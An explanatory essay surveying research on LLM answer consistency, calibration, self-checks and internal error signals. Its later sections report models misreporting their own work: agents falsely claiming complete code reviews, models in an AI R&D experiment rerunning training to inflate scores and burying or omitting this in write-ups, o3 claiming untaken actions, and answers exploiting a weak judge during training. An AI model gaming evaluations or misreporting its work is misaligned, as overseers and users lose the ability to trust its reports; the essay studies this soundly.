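One of their examples concerns Tarracino, a bar owner who retired in 1989. Without retrieval, Llama3-8B-Instruct mostly chose an option giving 1992. With retrieval, some paraphrases brought up the right document and the model answered correctly, while others didn't, and self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45. Ganesh and colleagues rightly count this as added instability. It may also help a reader who asks twice, since differing answers reveal an error that consistent answers would have hidden.

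### Whether rigid scoring explains the changes

The study covers only multiple-choice questions, although people mostly ask chatbots open ones. The models have at most 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the newest belong to the Llama 3 family. Nobody checked whether the machine-made paraphrases kept the original meaning. On one of the smaller tests, the worked examples sometimes included the test question itself. This gave the model an extra hint, so those prompts were not strictly equivalent.

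A broader objection is that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are marked. A program that looks for "B" will reject "(2)", even if the model picked the right option but labelled it differently. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six tests with 12 prompt templates each. It compared this rigid marking with a second language model that judged whether an answer meant the same as the reference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under rigid marking ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points under rigid marking and half a point with the judge. The ranking of the open models also became much more stable with the judge, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

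This invalidates much of the older evidence about swings in test scores. It does much less to weaken the evidence about individual answers, because Ganesh and colleagues found thousands of changed choices even though the standard deviation in accuracy was small. Hua and colleagues had human annotators mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, every template led to the same mark. Hua and colleagues read this as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but it also means that on 27% of questions at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. These changes appeared even with human marking and with random sampling turned off.

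SimpleQA had the highest agreement between marks, 88%, but this can include questions that a model answered differently each time, because 12 different wrong answers to a question all receive the same mark.

The objection does apply to Ganesh and colleagues' own method, since they scored options by probability. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) shows that such scores depend partly on how the options are phrased. Giving each option the score of its best paraphrase shrank the measured gaps by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the ARC tests. So some of the changed choices on Med-HALT and Wiki-FACTOR might not have appeared in written answers.

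A better test uses open questions, checked paraphrases and marking that accepts different phrasings. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, ran one on 13 models. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase each question, threw out versions that shared too many words with the original, and used GPT-4.1-mini again, together with a second model, to discard any whose meaning had drifted. Human annotators who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92–98% of cases. The models answered with sampling turned off. GPT-4.1's results were typical of the stronger models:

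| Test | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with conflicting outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

The pattern that Ganesh and colleagues found in older models therefore also appears in free-form answers. Average scores fall by a few points at most, but the outcome changes on far more questions. Larger models and models that wrote out their reasoning were more consistent, but all were affected. The pattern also appears in specialised systems. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, an October 2026 study of four models that answer questions about pathology slides, detected no change in accuracy when questions were paraphrased, even though 8–23% of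 the answers changed.

Faghih and colleagues' study found conflicts on up to 47% of questions, but a conflict on its two factual tests need not involve a right answer, because an outcome can be right, wrong or "not attempted". The small model Qwen-3 1.7B had conflicts on 47% of SimpleQA questions but got only about 1% right, so nearly all its conflicts must have been between a wrong answer under one wording and an abstention under another. Whether a model says that it doesn't know can depend on how the question is worded, which makes abstention a less dependable warning.

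Faghih and colleagues also tried to use the effect by having models paraphrase a question before answering it. Accuracy on a subset of SimpleQA rose for six of the seven models, but so did the share of wrong answers, because those six abstained less. GPT-3.5 went from 9% right and 40% wrong to 12% right and 68% wrong. Scoring by accuracy alone again favored guessing, since it treats a wrong answer the same as an abstention. If each wrong answer lost a point, five of the six models would score lower than before, and GPT-4o, the only model whose accuracy fell, would score higher.

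### Different answers to an identical prompt

The same wording can also produce different answers, because chatbots usually pick their tokens partly by chance. Even setting the temperature to zero often doesn't eliminate this variation.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, explains why. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the large number, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A language model performs enormous numbers of these additions for every token.

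The order of the sums matters mainly because it varies. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the software divides up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between users. The differences are usually too small to affect anything, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

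To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies were all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". After the company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 replies were the same. The new software was slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

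Both birthplaces are correct, and plenty of other variation is similarly harmless. *Ask Again* (2026) measured how much commercial services' answers vary by repeatedly asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity questions that call for a list, collecting about 20,000 answers each from ChatGPT and Gemini. Fewer than one pair of answers in a thousand matched word for word. The lists in the answers were much more alike. ChatGPT's scored about 0.95 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical, and Gemini's scored about 0.69. A check that compares only wording would therefore flag almost every pair, so a useful check has to compare the claims in the answers.

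Faghih and colleagues turned sampling off so that any change would come from the wording, but that setting does not guarantee identical replies from commercial models such as GPT-4.1. Part of the 30% on SimpleQA may be variation that would have appeared without any rewording. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare how often answers disagree across wordings with how often they disagree across repeated runs of the same wording.

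### Leading models and agents in 2026

Current models are far more consistent than those Ganesh and colleagues tested, at least on easy material. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), from November, runs each question four times to measure what it calls the reliability floor. The table shows some of its results. The columns for mixed results and repeated failures are calculated from two published figures, the share of questions a model got right at least once and the share it got right every time. The last column applies the strictest standard to families of four related questions, with four attempts at each.

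| Model and effort setting | Right on a single attempt | Right all four times | Mixed | Wrong all four times | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 90.7% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 74.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 93.4% | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, highest | 85.7% | 80.7% | 9.2% | 10.1% | 49.7% |

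The two rows for GPT-6.2 Astra are the most informative. With more effort, mixed results almost vanish, but the share of questions the model gets wrong every time stays at 2.1%. At the highest setting, someone who ran each question four times and looked for disagreement would notice a problem on 0.4% of questions and miss one on 2.1%. Some of those repeated failures may be due to mistakes in the answer key, and the margins of error are around 1.5 points. Even so, the figures suggest that as models improve, errors that vary between runs may disappear faster than errors that recur every time.

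Results are different for longer tasks. An *agent* is a system in which a model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), also from November, gave coding agents each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five runs for only 9. For GPT-6 Astra, the numbers were 36 and 15. The higher-scoring model is thus the less dependable one for a user who runs a task once. Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score of all the models, within 0.4 points from run to run, but the least steady results on individual tasks. This is the same pattern as in Med-HALT, but in a model years newer and with no change in wording.

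Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested both repetition and rewording. They took 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and two sets of tasks: GAIA, which involves web browsing and files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times with the original instructions and also received five paraphrases. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, their outcome consistency is

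(2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. Five successes or five failures give 1, a split of four to one gives 0.36, and a split of three to two gives 0.04. (The first preprint used a faulty formula that set every split to zero, so its figures are too low.)

In the corrected results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87 for consistency. The four most accurate agents, which complete 75–80% of tasks, score between 0.81 and 0.87. A score of 0.85 could mean that an agent gets the same result in four of five runs on about a quarter of its tasks and in all five runs on the rest. The least accurate agent, which completes 17% of tasks, scores 0.80 because failing every time also counts as consistent.

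To measure the effect of rewording, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions by its accuracy on the originals. The ratios range from 0.76 to 0.96, so the worst-affected agent succeeds about a quarter less often on the paraphrases. The same agents mostly coped well when researchers deliberately made their tools fail. Because the ratio compares averages, tasks that fail only when reworded cancel out tasks that succeed only when reworded, so it probably understates how many individual results change.

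Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. That holds for their tasks, but the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 in *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that it doesn't hold everywhere. On tightly specified work, models can be almost perfectly repeatable. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 extracted 25 facts from technical datasheets and got every one right in every repeat, while the smaller Qwen3.6-27B had the same result each time on only 13. Logic puzzles fall in between. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) paired questions with logical reformulations, such as a double negation, and counted how often a model got both right. Overall, GPT-5.4 did so 87% of the time and o4-mini 97%. But o4-mini also answered three quarters of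 SimpleQA's questions wrongly, so a model that reasons consistently can still be unreliable about facts.

An agent can do different things to the same patient on repeated runs and still get the same pass-or-fail score. Bellibatlu and colleagues had two small open models work on de-identified patient records in a test environment and examined the medical orders they placed. With sampling on, the larger model's orders varied within all 43 groups of five identical runs in which it ordered anything. In 26 of those groups, it placed an order on some runs and none on others, and nothing in the record of a run marks an order as missing. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark returned the same failing verdict for materially different orders. Both models are much weaker than the leading ones, so these rates don't carry over to stronger models.

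Only some differences between runs are signs of error. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models on 19 office tasks, ten times each. The final replies almost never matched word for word, and the details that agents passed to their tools, such as search terms, varied a good deal without any clear link to failure. But agents succeeded 90% of the time when they used nearly the same sequence of tools across runs, and 61% of the time when the sequence varied more. Variation in the sequence can therefore help detect errors even when nobody knows the right answer. The correlation with success was a modest 0.32, however, and this signal misses mistakes that an agent repeats in every run.

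## What models say when asked whether they are right

The easiest way to check an answer is to ask the model that gave it whether it is right. This takes one more question and does not require an outside source or access to the model's internals. It might also catch an error that the model repeats on every run, which comparing runs cannot do. How much it helps depends on how often the model answers yes when it was right and when it was wrong.

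### A self-check on trivia questions

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 7,227 trivia questions. The model first gave a short answer and chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a second prompt, it saw the question and its answer and was asked whether the answer was correct, with only "Y" or "N" allowed. In a third, it saw that verdict and was asked for the correct answer. The temperature was zero throughout, so a better second answer could not come from random sampling.

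Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right at the first attempt. In the self-check it approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. For 1,000 answers, those rates work out as follows:

| | Passed by the self-check | Flagged as wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Wrong answers | 167 | 78 | 245 |
| Total | 907 | 93 | 1,000 |

About 84% of the flagged answers (78 of 93) are wrong, so a flag is a good reason to look something up. A pass is only weak evidence that an answer is right, because about 18% of the answers that pass are still wrong, compared with 24.5% of all answers.

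On the second attempt, accuracy rose to 79.2%, a net gain of 37 right answers per 1,000. Gemma was better at detecting wrong answers than at correcting them. It changed nearly all the wrong answers it had flagged and about a quarter of the wrong ones it had not flagged, but only about a third of the replacements were right.

These rates are for trivia only. The researchers repeated the experiment on MNLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs of the first two kinds, Gemma approved nearly all its answers, so the self-check was of little use. On the "neither" pairs, it approved 55% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones. With a first-attempt accuracy of 59.4%, the self-check would flag about 269 right answers and 268 wrong ones in every 1,000. About half of the flagged answers would therefore be wrong, compared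 with five in six on trivia.

Gemma was much better at rejecting another model's wrong answers than its own. For 1,929 of the trivia questions, the researchers had GPT-4o write three wrong answers: one plausible, one easy to dismiss and one from an unrelated field. Gemma approved 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the easy ones and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. It still approved at least 97% of right answers.

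A simpler explanation for this apparent favouritism is that Gemma could answer most of those questions correctly, so it had something to compare the planted answer with. When it replaced a planted answer, the replacement was right 83–89% of the time. Its own errors come, by definition, from questions it had just failed to answer correctly. A self-check therefore has to work on the questions where the model is least able to judge an answer.

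### Looking back at a finished answer

It is not obvious that a model can reject its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues approach this question using a distinction from research on human and animal decisions. *First-order* confidence comes from the same signal that selected the answer, which for a language model means the token probabilities. At temperature zero, the chosen answer scores higher than the alternatives on this measure, so the signal gives no reason to prefer a different one. *Second-order* confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation, made once the answer is complete.

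Their analogy is the difference between recall and recognition. Someone trying to remember who directed a film may come up with a name and recognise that it is wrong without being able to recall the right one. The equivalent in a language model would be a computation that assesses how well the finished answer fits the question.

The "Y" or "N" verdict draws on something besides the token probabilities of the answer. If it only reflected those probabilities, they should predict it. But among Gemma's wrong answers, the token probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which ones it would flag, while its stated confidence predicted this with an AUROC of at least 0.70.

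But the researchers overstate the contrast when they write that a first-order signal rules out error detection. Such a signal can't show that another answer is better, but a low token probability may mean the model was guessing. In this experiment, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly above the 0.74 for stated confidence, so either would have worked about equally well for deciding which answers to distrust.

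The model seems to evaluate its answer before it is asked to check it. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the line break right after the answer, before the model had processed the instruction to check. The probe predicted the model's later verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.80 for stated confidence alone and 0.91 for a predictor that combined stated confidence, token probabilities and whether the answer was right. The model's stated confidence therefore leaves out a good deal of information that its activations contain.

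However, that information is about the verdict, which is often wrong. A probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would approve 68% of Gemma's errors, just as Gemma did. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model favoured "Y" over "N", but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. This result does not fully support the paper's claim that the activations hold more information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence does. It also does not show whether a probe trained on the correctness of the answers would do better.

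When Gemma changed a wrong answer, neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted whether the change would succeed. A probe at the same position predicted this with an AUROC of 0.61, which is better than chance but too weak to act on.

To test whether the model uses the information the probe reads, the researchers overwrote the answer in the prompt with averaged, meaningless values. Gemma could then hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activations only at the line break in one middle layer brought back about 74% of that ability. Erasing only the line break's activations made no difference, because the last token of the answer carries much the same information. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results, though both models are much less capable than the current leading models.

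### How sure leading models say they are

A user can also ask a model how confident it is, instead of whether it is right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) asked leading models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In the "clean" version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated 123 answers 90 or higher. Those ratings averaged 98.5, and 83% of the answers were right.

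In the version with buried evidence, the model rated 118 answers at 90 or more and only five lower. Four of those five were wrong, but the model's other 22 wrong answers were in the top group, where nothing distinguished them from the 96 right ones. As in Gemma's self-check, an expression of doubt is informative, but its absence tells the reader little. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely.

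Small models do worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, models with three to nine billion parameters answer close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

Other tests give a better picture. *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) scores models on multiple-choice questions with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. Stating 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so a model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right. Two models beat the human tester. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.103. Unusually, it was right more often than its stated confidence implied, on all four types of question. The worst, Gemini 3.1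 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and its confidence ratings clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

One person is a weak baseline for comparison, and confidence is easier to rate on multiple-choice questions than on open ones because the model can see the alternatives. Still, the result shows that stated confidence is sometimes informative. Calibration on *ConfidenceBench* generally improved with model size and reasoning effort, though newer models were not always better than older ones.

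Even a model that states more confidence when it is right may abandon a right answer when challenged. *Certainty robustness* (2026) compared the confidence that four models stated for right and wrong answers, then challenged the answers. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all tended to state more confidence when they were right, while Llama 4 Scout was overconfident on its wrong answers. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way extremely easily when the user flatly contradicted it. Someone who tests an answer by objecting to it may therefore learn more about how the model responds to objections than about whether the answer is right.

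Some of the error in models' stated confidence may arise when an internal signal is turned into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's activations contain a fairly well-calibrated estimate of its accuracy, but that its stated confidence varies along an almost unrelated direction. Reading off the estimate and pushing the stated number to match it improved calibration in every model tested. Users of commercial chatbots can't do this themselves, but the result suggests that developers could get better confidence reports from the models they already have.

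### Hedging instead of staying silent

Better calibration alone would not remove confident errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that models mainly lack the ability to tell their individual right answers from their wrong ones. The paper reviews published AUROC values for confidence signals on realistic factual questions and finds most between 0.70 and 0.85. Gemma's AUROC of 0.74 for stated confidence is typical of that range.

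They then simulated how much such a signal helps a model that declines to answer when its confidence is low. The simulated model is well calibrated, has an AUROC of 0.71 and starts with 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still has to withhold about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above. Yona and colleagues say no published method reaches that level on questions that depend on knowledge.

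Gemma has almost the same error rate, but its self-check is more lenient. Withholding every answer it flags would lose only 15 of 755 right answers, but would leave most of the errors in place. Developers have a reason to prefer a lenient check, since users notice a refusal more readily than an error.

Yona and colleagues propose that models answer and hedge, with the doubt in the wording matching how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. They call this *faithful uncertainty*. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. Declining to answer would remove 40 errors and 60 right answers. Giving all 100 with a suitable hedge would keep the right answers, and the 40 wrong ones would no longer be confident errors.

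This goal is attractive because a model can reach it without having the correct answer. Its wording only has to match its own state, which is available inside the network. Yona and colleagues respond to the possible objection that people prefer decisive answers and would find constant hedging tiresome. They say a hedge can apply to a single date or line of code and leave the rest alone, which seems right for long answers but helps less when the whole answer is one date.

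It is difficult to train a model to reply "I don't know" only when it should. A training example with that reply is right only for a model that can't answer the question, and the questions a model can answer change during training. A fixed set of examples will therefore teach it to reply "I don't know" to some questions it can answer and to be confident on some it can't. It may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure, whether or not it can answer. A reader could not tell from the wording whether a hedge came from such a shortcut or reflected the model's actual uncertainty.

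Even perfectly faithful hedging would not mark persistent errors, because a model that would give the same wrong answer every time reports its state accurately when it expresses confidence. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and see no remedy for them except more knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that they may make up most of the errors that remain in the best models on easy material.

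### Training a model to report its faults

Developers can also train a model to give a fuller self-report than a confidence rating. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, the developer asks it for a "confession". The model then lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgement calls.

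The training uses two separate rewards. One grader scores the main answer on the usual qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness. Another scores the confession only on whether it is honest and complete, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task and admits it therefore loses no reward for the admission. Without this separation, the admission would lower the reward, and training would favour not admitting faults.

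In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter from a chef in which the sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes in its reasoning that exact counts are hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then puts a word count in brackets after every sentence. The first three sentences are labeled 12, 18 and 12 but have 11, 19 and 20 words. The model writes in its confession that it failed to meet the word counts.

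In tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then did not confess in an average of 4.4% of all answers. The share of faults that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be about one in eleven if half the answers broke an instruction, and nearly half if only a tenth did. The 4.4% therefore can't be compared with the 68% of errors that Gemma approved, because the 68% is a share of wrong answers, not of all answers.

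OpenAI also tested an easily fooled grader by training the model with a weaker model as judge of both its answers and its confessions. The answers increasingly exploited the judge's weaknesses, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. The confessions became more accurate over the same training, and eventually the model admitted nearly all its failures to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that would convince the judge. The experiment was small and used one model, but it is good evidence that self-reports can improve with training even when answers don't.

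When confessions failed, the cause was almost always ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model did not recognise. This limits what the method can do about fabrication. In the chef's letter, the model had already noted in its reasoning that the counts might be off, and it could check them against the letter. An agent that claims to have run a test can likewise check the list of commands it ran. But if a model invents a birthday, the conversation contains no record that the date was a guess.

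Yona and colleagues make the same distinction more strongly. They read OpenAI's underlying research as showing that the ability to confess misconduct does not carry over to hallucinations, because training cannot make a model report an error that it does not represent internally. This is probably too strong, since Gemma flagged nearly a third of its errors when it checked its trivia answers, even though it had no record to consult. Confession training might get a model to report errors like these, but it would probably help much less with the rest, which Gemma approved when asked directly.

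### Reports on work already done

Nearly every agent task ends with a self-report, a summary of what the agent did. These summaries are often false, even though the record of the agent's actions is in the text it has just processed. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not taken.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often current agents overclaim. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked each model to report how its review had covered the files. Each collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers did not break any tools, withhold files or encourage the agents to cut corners.

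The researchers then compared the final report with the log of what the agent had opened. Their standard was lenient, since a single line unique to a file was enough to count that file as opened. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In about a fifth of those incomplete runs, the agent disclosed the gap in its report. In 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 52.8% it falsely claimed a complete review. The table gives results for five of the models, with 100 runs each.

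| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention a gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually didn't mention gaps in its coverage. Claude Opus 5 always described its coverage, but when it had skipped files, its description was wrong more often than not. An omission may be less of a problem for users than a false description, because it leaves them room to ask what was covered.

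Claims of a complete review were very unreliable. Across all 12 models, 409 runs falsely claimed a complete review, and only 366 runs had opened every file. Even if all 366 had also made the claim, more than half of the claims would have been false.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. These agents presumably missed more because they read less, but their false claims also give the user no reason to check again. In a further experiment, instructing agents to share the work among helper agents led them to cover more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete still came with a misleading report.

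Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the reports into these categories, so some labels may be wrong, but the counts of opened files come directly from the logs. The criterion doesn't require judging intent. It also distinguishes these errors from a false birthday, because the agent already had the evidence against its claim in its context. Confession training should be best at exposing errors of this kind, and asking for a confession at the end of the same review tasks would test this directly.

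A report can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human invention's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

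Both models' write-ups suggested success. When progress stalled, the models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better-looking score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. In its transcript, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whatever the explanation, someone who read only the write-up would have missed the warning in the transcript.

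Agents sometimes correct themselves without a prompt to confess. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which research agents shared a server for their papers, a set of chat rooms and a ledger that linked reported numbers to the files behind them. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all and often within hours of announcing a result. Others could rerun these agents' code, which may have helped. The count includes only the mistakes that the agents found, so it doesn't show what share of their false claims they withdrew.

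## What can be read from inside the model

Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can record its token probabilities and activations and check them for signs of error, without asking the model anything. These records help most with errors about unfamiliar subjects and much less with errors about things the model seems to have learned.

### Token probabilities

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tried token probabilities as a warning on six open models with one to eight billion parameters. Each model answered 700 short factual questions, and a model from another family marked the answers. For an answer of m tokens, the confidence score was the average logarithm of the token probabilities:

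score = (1/m) × [ln P(token 1) + … + ln P(token m)]

Averaging stops a long answer from scoring low just because it is long, but it can also hide uncertainty about a single token. Suppose a model gives a surname a probability of 0.2 and every other token 0.95. The score corresponds to a typical probability of 0.44 per token in a two-token answer and 0.81 in a ten-token answer, although the surname's probability is 0.2 in both.

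The score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86, depending on the model. To see what that leaves uncaught, suppose that 250 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that the user accepts false alarms on a tenth of the right ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the outcome is as follows:

| AUROC | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Wrong answers missed |
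|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 75 | 85 | 165 |
| 0.80 | 75 | 116 | 134 |
| 0.86 | 75 | 149 | 101 |

Even at the top of the range, two errors in five get through.

Asaria and colleagues then trained each model to reply "I'm not sure" to questions on which its original score had been low. Before the training, Llama-3.1-8B got 44.5% of the questions wrong. Afterwards it answered only 38% of them and got 16.4% of those wrong. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from 445 to about 62, but right answers also fell, from 555 to about 318. The results were about the same when the researchers used marked answers to decide where a model should abstain. Token probabilities may therefore be able to replace marked answers in this kind of training, though the experiment used only one training run per model and could have missed a small difference.

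A more lenient cut-off kept more right answers but also far more wrong ones. At that cut-off, 36% of all questions received wrong answers that scored too high for the method to flag. Asaria and colleagues call these the dominant failure of their method.

A wrong answer can score high because the score measures how expected the words are. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) measured the perplexity of small models on sentences about real and invented history. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting each token was, on average, as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, sentences about real events averaged 10.2. The statement that Napoleon Bonaparte was the first person to send an email had a perplexity of 7.9, so its words were more predictable to the model than those of the average true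 sentence. Presumably "was the first person to" is such a common phrase that its familiarity outweighed the absurd ending.

On average, though, invented history was harder for the models to predict, which gave it a higher perplexity. The researchers trained one model from scratch on classical Chinese texts and gave it 92 sentences of each kind. Its perplexity averaged 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for sentences in which a real figure did something invented. Six of the eight models they tested, in three languages, showed a similar gap, and the exceptions were the two smallest Japanese models.

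None of the eight models used phrases such as "I don't know" significantly more often when replying to questions it had no basis for answering. The classical Chinese model used them more often on familiar questions (8.3% of replies, against 3.5%), apparently because officials in the old texts politely claim not to know before they answer. As training went on, the gap in perplexity grew, but expressions of doubt became no more frequent.

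These models were not further trained to be assistants, and the largest had 1.56 billion parameters, so we can infer little from them about how chatbots word their replies. But they show that a model can learn from text which events are implausible without learning to state this in its output. The researchers wrote the test sentences, so perplexity here measures how unlikely a supplied claim is according to the model. Detecting an error in the model's own answer is harder, because the model generates words to which it assigns high probability.

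### Errors on questions the model can answer

A low token probability suggests a guess, but a model can also be wrong about something it usually gets right. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sort errors by whether the model has the knowledge it needs and whether it is certain of its wrong answer. To test for knowledge, they asked each of three open models (seven to nine billion parameters) every question six times, once at temperature zero and five times with some randomness. They counted a model as having the knowledge if all six answers were right and as lacking it if all six were wrong. They left out the 3–5% of questions that fell in between.

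They then put the known questions into different prompts. Some told the model to be accurate, some imitated a hesitant user, and one described a struggling student and contained typos. With these prompts, the models made wording-dependent errors on 4–6% of the known questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 7–14% of those from Natural Questions, a set of general factual questions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for responses that are "truthful and meticulously accurate".

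Six right answers are indirect evidence of knowledge, so Simhi and colleagues checked their sorting by *steering*, which means altering the activations while the model answers. They averaged the activations at the end of right answers and at the end of wrong ones, and added a multiple of the difference:

new activation = old activation + α × (average for right answers − average for wrong answers)

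The number α sets the strength of the change, which was applied to 48 *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Steering can't supply a fact that the network doesn't contain, so it should help only when the network already has the knowledge. It corrected up to 22% of the errors the network made despite having the knowledge, and under 8% of other errors.

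The difference is good evidence that the two groups really differ, but weaker evidence about any single error, since about four in five of the errors made despite knowledge remained wrong after the steering. Some answers in the other group also became right. This may have been luck, or a model may hold a fact that it failed to produce in six attempts.

Simhi and colleagues measured a model's certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, the questions and the measure, between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the right answer fell on the certain side of the cut-off.

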